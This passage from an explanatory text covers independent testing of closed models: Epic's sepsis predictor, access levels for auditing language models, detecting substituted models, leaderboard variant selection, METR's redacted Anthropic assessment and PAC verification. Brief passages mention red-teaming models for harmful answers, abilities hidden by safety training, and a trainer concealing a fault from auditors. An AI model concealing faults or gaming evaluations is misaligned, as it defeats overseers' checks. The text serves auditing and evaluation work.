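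Those patients can come from the original trial if an independent body withholds some of the records from the company before it trains the model. A trainer can only make a spoof fit the examples it has seen. In the drug example, the company ran the study and had every record from the start, so nobody else had records that were new to the company.

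## A proprietary sepsis model tested by outsiders

Hospitals that buy a prediction model, unlike the outside tester in the drug example, have new patients to test it on and later learn what happened to each one. This allowed outside researchers to test the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns hospital staff when a patient is at risk of sepsis.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing, so even a few hours' reliable warning would be valuable.

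### How the model reached hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems makes the software that more than half of American hospitals use to keep patients' records. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside this software. The first version is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and medicines. The model updates each patient's score several times an hour and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Epic recommended one between 5 and 8.

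By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. They had reasons besides accuracy to adopt it. It came with the record software, and a STAT News investigation found that Epic gave financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

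Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. It published neither the data nor a peer-reviewed account of the model's performance. But it told Fierce Healthcare that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read about the model's training and accuracy on a private website.

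### AUROC, sensitivity and alert burden

The AUROC measures how often a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random one without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 7, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six possible pairs with one patient from each group, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

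The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it stays the same whatever threshold a hospital chooses and doesn't show how many alerts staff will get. The threshold does affect sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases the model catches, and alert burden, the work that alerts create. Researchers often measure alert burden as the number of patients staff must check to find one true case. This number is 1 divided by the positive predictive value, and it tends to be high because sepsis is uncommon.

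### The first independent test

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published the first independent validation. They took the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's scores before the onset of sepsis with what happened to the patients. Epic had not used Michigan's data to develop the model. With the hospital's threshold of 6, the results were:

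| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's range, and the sample was large enough that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged, and only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The hospital would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

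Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic said the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

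The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC. A higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of the cases, and Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic recommended. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. Whether finding them justifies the extra checks depends on how long a check takes and how much earlier treatment would help.

### What counts as sepsis, and what counts as early

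Singh said that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, not that its analysis was wrong. Epic had labelled patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. According to the University of Michigan, he objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. A model trained on these labels learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

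A prediction also has to come early enough to be useful. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the first version on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan in three ways. They kept the definition of sepsis the same but changed which of the model's scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that are correct |
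|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. This is a form of leakage, similar to predicting wheat rust from records of fungicide spraying.

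Leakage may not account for the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because the model also has less information earlier in a patient's stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger drop suggests that it relied partly on what clinicians had already noticed, but much of the drop would probably have happened anyway.

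### Results at other hospitals

The first version's performance also varied between hospitals. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, which may be the hospitals that most want a warning system. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

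The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies of the first version and found an average AUROC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation in the results to real differences rather than chance. With more than 900,000 encounters, chance has so little effect that even modest differences between hospitals would produce a high percentage. The figure still means that the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

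Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model's first version on 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. They found that 7.6% of alerts were correct if sepsis had to follow within six hours, and 31.4% if it could occur at any time during the hospital stay. The second figure includes alerts that came too late, since in half of these cases the patient already had sepsis when the alert appeared.

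### Version 2

Epic released a new version of the model in August 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company had started work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. Version 2 adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Hospitals can retrain version 2 on their own patients' data.

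Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it on their own past patients. They used data collected after each system put the new model into use. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study:

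| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1, running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, and this time the outside results were broadly similar. Version 2 still had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

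Staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one when the researchers judged every score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. The thresholds also differed so much that one hospital couldn't safely copy another's. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases.

Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour in hospital until a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. They made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases.

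The AUROCs are probably higher than they would be for admitted patients alone, because the study included people who visited an emergency department and went home. Most of them are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. The two systems with the highest AUROCs, Emory and MetroHealth, had a median stay of only about five hours. Including these short visits makes it unfair to compare version 2's figures with the 0.63 from 2021, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions on the same patients.

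As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### The same scores under three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested how much the definition of sepsis alone can change a model's measured performance. They trained version 2 on past patients of Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, then ran it on 198,494 new encounters without showing the scores to clinicians. They compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis: the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals' care, the one the CDC uses to track sepsis, and Sepsis-3.

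| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| CDC | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The AUPRC is roughly the average share of alerts that are correct as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The model is best at predicting Medicare's version of sepsis by AUROC, but best at predicting Sepsis-3 by AUPRC. The measures disagree partly because a model that guesses at random has an AUPRC about equal to the share of encounters with sepsis, which is higher under Sepsis-3. The model's AUPRC is about 13 times that baseline for Medicare's definition, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for the CDC's, which ranks the definitions in the same order as AUROC.

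The mix of patients affected the AUROC even more than the definition of sepsis did. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition was only 0.75.

### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

Version 2 produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays three days gets 288. Researchers usually reduce these to one number, the patient's highest score. Suppose the model raises six false alarms on the patient's first day and a correct one a few hours before sepsis begins on the third. Evaluating the model per patient can count this as a single success, although the nurses had to respond to seven alerts.

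In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 per patient and per prediction on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals that had not retrained it on their own patients. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient, with six false alerts for every true one, and 0.62 per prediction, with 24. They also simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as some hospitals do to spare their staff. An early false alert could then silence a later, correct one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53.

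They argue that per-patient scoring overstates the model's performance because it treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For a patient with sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. For a patient without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

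In a different group of patients, taking the highest score can put the model at a disadvantage. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours, while those without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours and so had much longer to reach a high score. This may have made the first version look worse than it was.

Per-prediction results also depend on the method. Wong and colleagues, whose hospitals had tuned the model, found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for predictions of sepsis within 12 hours, well above 0.62. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis was most common, did not raise the model's result.

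### Why the first version fell short, and how outsiders found out

Timing is the best-supported explanation for version 1's poor results, because the AUROC at a single hospital fell from 0.87 to 0.62 when the researchers excluded scores from after onset. The effect of Epic's labels is harder to separate from that of distribution shift. Dutta and colleagues cite a study at another hospital that also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. This suggests that the labels mattered, but that hospital's patients also differed from Michigan's. Separating the two effects would require applying Michigan's definition to the patients in Epic's own tests, and outsiders don't have those records. It is also unclear which change made version 2 better, since Epic changed the model type, the labels and the training method together.

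Researchers could establish all this without Epic's training data. Epic had not used these hospitals' patients to develop the first version, and staff had recorded what happened to them. The model was already running in the hospitals' systems, which stored its scores. Hospitals had trained version 2 on their own records, so the researchers tested it on later patients. Mass General Brigham and the Boston hospitals also ran it at first without showing alerts to doctors, so the alerts couldn't change how patients were treated and thereby change the labels.

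A hospital needs data scientists to test a model this way, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. The first version of Epic's model had been on the market for about three years before the Michigan study appeared. In that time, a patient or a hospital without Epic's software could not run the same test.

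## What outsiders can check in a closed model

Hospitals could test Epic's model because it ran inside their own systems and they later learned which patients had sepsis. A company that subscribes to a commercial language model can usually only send text to the provider's computers and get text back, and the provider can change how it processes that text without telling anyone. The fifth premise is that whoever relies on a score can confirm the other four. With a closed model, their ability to do so depends mostly on what the developer lets outsiders see.

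### Four levels of access

With black-box access, an outsider can send inputs and see outputs. With partial internal access, they can also see some information from inside the model, such as the probabilities of possible next words or written reasoning that ordinary users don't see. With the full weights, they can run, inspect and retrain a copy. A company can also give an outsider access to its training data, usage logs, internal results and staff without sharing the weights.

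| Access | Is the test fresh? | Does it match deployment? | Is it the same system? | Are there enough examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Yes, if the outsider writes new questions | Yes, for the outsider's own inputs | Only for the interface tested, on that day | Only for fairly common failures |
| Partial internal | Weak hints of memorised questions | No further help | Some signs that the model recognises a test | Near misses help to forecast rare failures |
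| Full weights | A secret test can stay secret | No further help | Fixes the model, but not the product around it | Unlimited runs and targeted searches |
| Data, logs and staff | Can search the training data and count discarded variants | Can compare test inputs with real ones | Can see what the company actually serves | Can look for rare failures in real use |

Black-box access is enough to run useful tests, such as the agronomist's measurement of the leaf model's accuracy in growers' fields. A test like that can replace the company's own test, but it doesn't show whether the company ran its test properly.

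Getting more information from a developer can also mean relying more on its word. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mainly through an API, a connection that lets programs send requests to a model. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they were not enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, but it relied mostly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic had run the benchmarks itself, and there were far more of them than METR could have run in that time.

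### Training data that outsiders can't search

Only the developer of a closed model can check for contamination the obvious way, by searching the training data for the test questions. Outsiders have to infer it from the model's answers, and the rewording audit by Opoku and Banahene would probably have missed even a ten-point gain from contamination.

Output probabilities are of limited help in determining whether a model trained on a given text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods that use them, choosing models with public training data so that the results could be checked. In most settings, the methods barely beat chance. One likely reason is that large models are trained on most texts only once or a few times, so any single text has little effect on the model.

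### Is it still the same model?

Even a well-designed outside test applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Developers update their models, and a company that resells access may substitute a compressed version to save money.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical question of whether two sources of answers have the same distribution.

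1. Send the same prompts several times to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model.
2. Measure how similar any two answers to a prompt are, for example by counting the positions where they have the same character.
3. Add the average similarity between two answers from the interface to the average between two from the trusted copy. Subtract twice the average between one answer from each. The result is called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, and it is zero in expectation if both sources have the same distribution.
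4. Mix the answers to each prompt, deal them at random into two groups and recompute the number. Do this many times. If the original number is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the sources differ.

Suppose that a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The interface answers "yes" 90% of the time and the trusted copy 60%. Two answers from the interface match with probability 0.82, two from the copy with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.58. The discrepancy is

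0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (its median power was 77.4%). The researchers then applied it to 31 commercial interfaces that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and the answers from 11 differed in distribution from those of the weights Meta had released. Those 11 were not necessarily worse, since a hidden watermark also changes the distribution of answers, and moving a model to different hardware can too.

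Outsiders can't make a trusted copy of a closed model to compare against, as they can with Llama, whose weights Meta publishes. Their only reference is the developer's own interface. A customer can test whether a reseller's answers match the developer's, or whether this month's answers match last month's. Neither comparison shows whether the developer is serving the model whose scores it published.

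Checking resellers is still worthwhile. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that advertised well-known models, in which 45.83% of the identity checks failed. Some recent tools monitor a single interface for changes over time or test for signs that a provider is sending some requests to a different model.

Xi's own method is for models whose providers stay anonymous. In August 2026 a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a site that gives access to many companies' models. Users had tried around 300 times to make it identify itself, without success. Xi instead used token counts. Tokens are the small pieces into which a model splits text, and the interface reported how many there were for each prompt. If two models split text in the same way, their counts should differ by a constant, because any hidden instructions add the same number of tokens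 every time. In the main comparison, Ox Alpha's count was exactly 75 higher on every prompt than that of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Three unrelated models also showed a constant or nearly constant difference on short prompts, but not on longer ones.

Three days after that analysis, the official announcement confirmed that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM-5.3 line. Token counts alone couldn't have identified the version, since the older GLM-5.2 matched just as well. Xi had inferred it from published settings such as the maximum input length. This is also only one confirmed success. Two models can split text identically and have quite different weights, so the method can detect a substituted model only if the substitute splits text differently.

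### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants there before choosing which to publish. The highest count, also reported in *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026), was 27 variants, which Meta tested in the period before it released Llama 4.

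Choosing the variant with the best score inflates that score, even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. If the variants differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real, and votes cast after the choice can correct the rest. But a reader who sees one score and doesn't know about the other 26 can't adjust for them, and querying the published model won't reveal how many there were.

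In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 on the Arena leaderboard, which put it second. A note in the announcement disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. Meta released a different version, which ranked 32nd when the Arena's operators tested it. The operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Outsiders could expose the mismatch fairly quickly because Meta had published the released model's weights. With a closed model, they would have had to rely on the company to offer the same version to the leaderboard and to its customers.

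### Secret tests have to go to the provider

A developer can train a model on a public test, by accident or on purpose. Keeping the questions secret prevents this until someone uses them to test a closed model. Only the provider can run the model, so the tester has to send the provider the questions. A contract can require the provider to delete them, but the tester can't see whether it did, and the next version of the model may have been trained on them.

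Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. Cruz and Aji cite GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic problems. On the original version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. After researchers removed faulty questions, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. If GSM8K had been secret, the two models might still look equally good.

Cruz and Aji propose an exam modelled on the mathematical olympiads, in which the questions are secret only until the models have answered them:

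1. The organisers publish the rules, the limits on computing and the scoring method, but not the questions or even the types of task.
2. They publish a hash value of the encrypted exam, so that others can check later that nobody has altered the file.
3. Participants submit their models and can't change them afterwards.
4. The organisers run every model with the same software.
5. They release the questions, the scoring code and the software, so that others can check the results.

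A company can still try hundreds of variants in private, but it has to choose one before anyone knows what the exam will test. Each exam would be unseen only the first time it was used, so the organisers would need new questions for every round.

The protection is weaker for closed models. The developer promises not to change the model version behind its interface, and the organisers can repeat a few questions to look for inconsistent answers. Cruz and Aji concede that these measures can't detect hidden routing to another model or the use of undisclosed tools. They would therefore report closed models' results separately, as less certain. Nobody has yet run such an exam, and one with only a few tasks might mostly reward the skills its organisers happened to pick. Such an exam would also leave the second premise untested, since a buyer's own work may look nothing like olympiad problems.

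### Permission to test and to publish

Outsiders may also need permission to test a closed model. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out that AI companies' terms of use often forbid work that safety researchers have to do, such as trying to provoke harmful answers. Researchers who do this in good faith may lose their accounts or face legal action. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but the company chooses who examines its models. Longpre and colleagues ask developers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules.

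Deeper access usually requires a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers negotiate these contracts case by case, seldom publish the terms, and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. For example, METR drafted its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, so readers can at least take it into account when they judge the summary.

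### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR obtained much deeper access later in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Readers of METR's estimate are in much the same position as a buyer who has been given a model's score, although the study wasn't about whether a model generalises. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

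They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

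Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe publicly, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

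The access still revealed something outsiders could not have found by questioning a model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public wording was consistent with that number but gave readers little idea how close it was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had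 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The weight METR's conclusions deserve therefore depends partly on its independence. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the models, and it has criticised the company before. In May 2026, it judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how staff used the model (METR, 2026). But METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. These disclosures make the assessment much more credible than an anonymous endorsement, but they can't replace the missing evidence. METR itself says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

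### Do the reasons for secrecy justify it?

Developers give three main reasons for withholding information. Someone could steal the weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Criminals could use the weights or details of the safeguards to get help with an attack. Competitors could learn how a developer trains its models.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. With access to the model's internal calculations, an auditor can search far more efficiently than by trial and error for inputs that make it fail. Retraining a copy can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Training data, documentation and internal test results help an auditor decide where to look.

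An auditor can run inspection tools on the developer's computers, through an interface that never releases the model's weights, or can work at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason not to hand out copies of the model, but a much weaker reason to refuse an inspection. Similarly, detailed instructions for defeating a safeguard may have to stay secret to prevent misuse, but an auditor can safely publish that the safeguard failed.

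Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the evidence for an auditor's conclusion may be what the company wants to protect. Anthropic gives a commercial reason for its redactions and a possible safety reason, since information that speeds up competitors could also speed up dangerous development. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered for any particular redaction. A company that alone decides what to redact can also remove evidence that is merely embarrassing, whether or not Anthropic did this. An independent referee could help by deciding disputed redactions, but would also have to see the secrets.

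How much access an auditor needs depends on what they want to establish. Black-box access is enough for a customer who only needs to know the average accuracy on its own documents. An auditor who needs to rule out a rare or hidden failure, or find out how a company obtained its published score, needs deeper access. Even the full weights may not be enough to rule out such a failure, since under certain cryptographic assumptions a dishonest trainer could hide a fault from anyone who reads them.

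### AI Assurance Levels

An "audit" can mean anything from a few days of questions to months inside a company, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor has checked and how much it has taken on trust.

At Level 1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. At Level 2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors take progressively less for granted at Levels 3 and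 4, and at Level 4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither of these two levels was technically or organisationally feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

They do not classify METR's later work at Anthropic, but by this outline it looks closer to Level 2 than to Level 1, and it was certainly not Level 4. METR saw private data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish and withdrew part of the planned inquiry.

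An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes its model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to expire when those conditions are no longer met. They would combine occasional deep inspections with automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits. Their recommendations on who should pay therefore need a careful look, but the levels are just as useful for describing what an auditor did.

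### What the law requires

Few laws require outside testing of AI models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and allows the European Commission to carry out its own evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

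California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers have to report how much they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. Companies including Anthropic have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Some laws require outside checks for a particular use. New York City makes employers that use automated hiring tools get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor compares how often the tool favours applicants of different sexes and races, but doesn't have to check whether the people it picks turn out to be good at the job.

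A buyer of an ordinary product like the leaf classifier mostly has to rely on general rules against misleading advertising. These can work, though usually only after the product is on the market. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, the model was trained mainly on academic writing and was 53% accurate in independent tests on general text. The settlement bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

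## Proving a claim about a model without disclosing it

An auditor inside a company can see a great deal, but the public has to rely on the auditor's judgement and on whatever the company lets the auditor publish. Cryptographers and security engineers are working on an alternative that lets a model's owner prove a specific claim about the model to someone who doesn't trust the owner. They call the owner the prover and the person checking the claim, who has less data or computing power, the verifier.

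A sound proof can still be of little use to a buyer, because the claim it proves may be very different from "this model will work". The methods differ in what they prove, the resources they require and what the verifier must still take on trust.

### Proving that a model is close to the best available

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked whether checking someone else's model can take less data than training one. They call their set-up PAC verification, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A client hires a company to find a good model in an agreed class H, such as all decision trees of a certain size. In the simplest version, both sides can draw labelled examples from the same distribution. They exchange messages, and the client then either accepts a model or rejects. The protocol must meet two conditions,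 each with high probability:

- Completeness: if the company is honest, the client accepts a model whose error is at most ε above the lowest error that any model in H achieves.
- Soundness: whatever a dishonest company does, the client either rejects or ends up with a model that good.

The client can measure a model's error to within ε using about 1/ε² examples, however complicated the model class is. Knowing whether an error of 15% is excellent or poor for that class is much harder, and the company can help with that.

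Suppose H contains only rules that call a leaf rusty when more than a certain share of its surface is orange. The company offers a cut-off with an error of 5%. It also reports that 4% of all leaves are rusty but less than 10% orange, and that another 4% are healthy but more than 20% orange. Any cut-off either misses all of those rusty leaves or is low enough to flag all of those healthy ones, so every cut-off has an error of at least 4%, and the company's is within one percentage point of the best. The client only has to confirm the two percentages, which takes far less work than searching for a better rule.

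Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to rules made of d separate cut-offs, each for its own range of inputs. Learning such a rule takes on the order of d examples, but the client can check one with about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee is weaker, since the accepted model's error may be up to twice the best possible, plus ε. The same paper describes a class of models for which checking takes about as many examples as learning, at least when the accepted model must come from that class.

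Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved a limit, for every class, on how much a prover can reduce the number of examples the verifier needs. The limit depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the models in the class can label in every possible way. Learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples, and the verifier always needs at least on the order of √d/ε². If d is a million, the prover's help can at best reduce a million examples to about a thousand, ignoring constants and the factor 1/ε². The limit holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution exactly.

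The proof uses d inputs that the model class can label in any way. In the first case, every label is a coin toss, so no model can have an error below 50%. In the second, each label is slightly more likely to match a hidden pattern than not, and a model that follows the pattern has an error of 50% minus ε. A single label looks like a coin toss in both cases. The verifier gets evidence of the pattern only when the same input appears more than once and its labels agree more often than chance, and repeats are rare until the sample reaches about √d examples.

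Gur, Jahanara and colleagues showed in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if even the honest prover may use unlimited computing power. In their setting a fixed function determines every label, whereas Mutreja and Shafer's limit covers data in which the same input can have different labels. No company has unlimited computing power, so the practical saving is likely to be much smaller.

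PAC verification suits a client who has commissioned a model and wants to know whether the company that built it did a good job. It doesn't keep the model private, because the client receives it. It also doesn't show that the model is accurate enough to use, which is what most buyers want to know, because even the best model in a class may be too inaccurate.

### Proving an average score

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies the claim that a fixed model has a stated average score on some distribution, which is closer to what buyers want to know. The average could be the model's accuracy or the share of its answers that a human judge finds harmful. The model can stay on the owner's computers because the verifier only needs to send it inputs.

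Suppose the wheat company claims an accuracy of 95%. The growers' cooperative wants to accept this if it is true and reject it if the true figure is more than one point away. The tolerance gap g, the distance between claims it should accept and claims it should reject, is then 0.01. The simplest protocol in the paper would run as follows:

1. The company fixes its model.
2. The cooperative collects fresh photographs, enough to bring the model's accuracy on them within a quarter of a point of its true accuracy, and sends them to the company.
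3. The company runs the model on all of them, has experts label them, and returns a list showing which answers were right.
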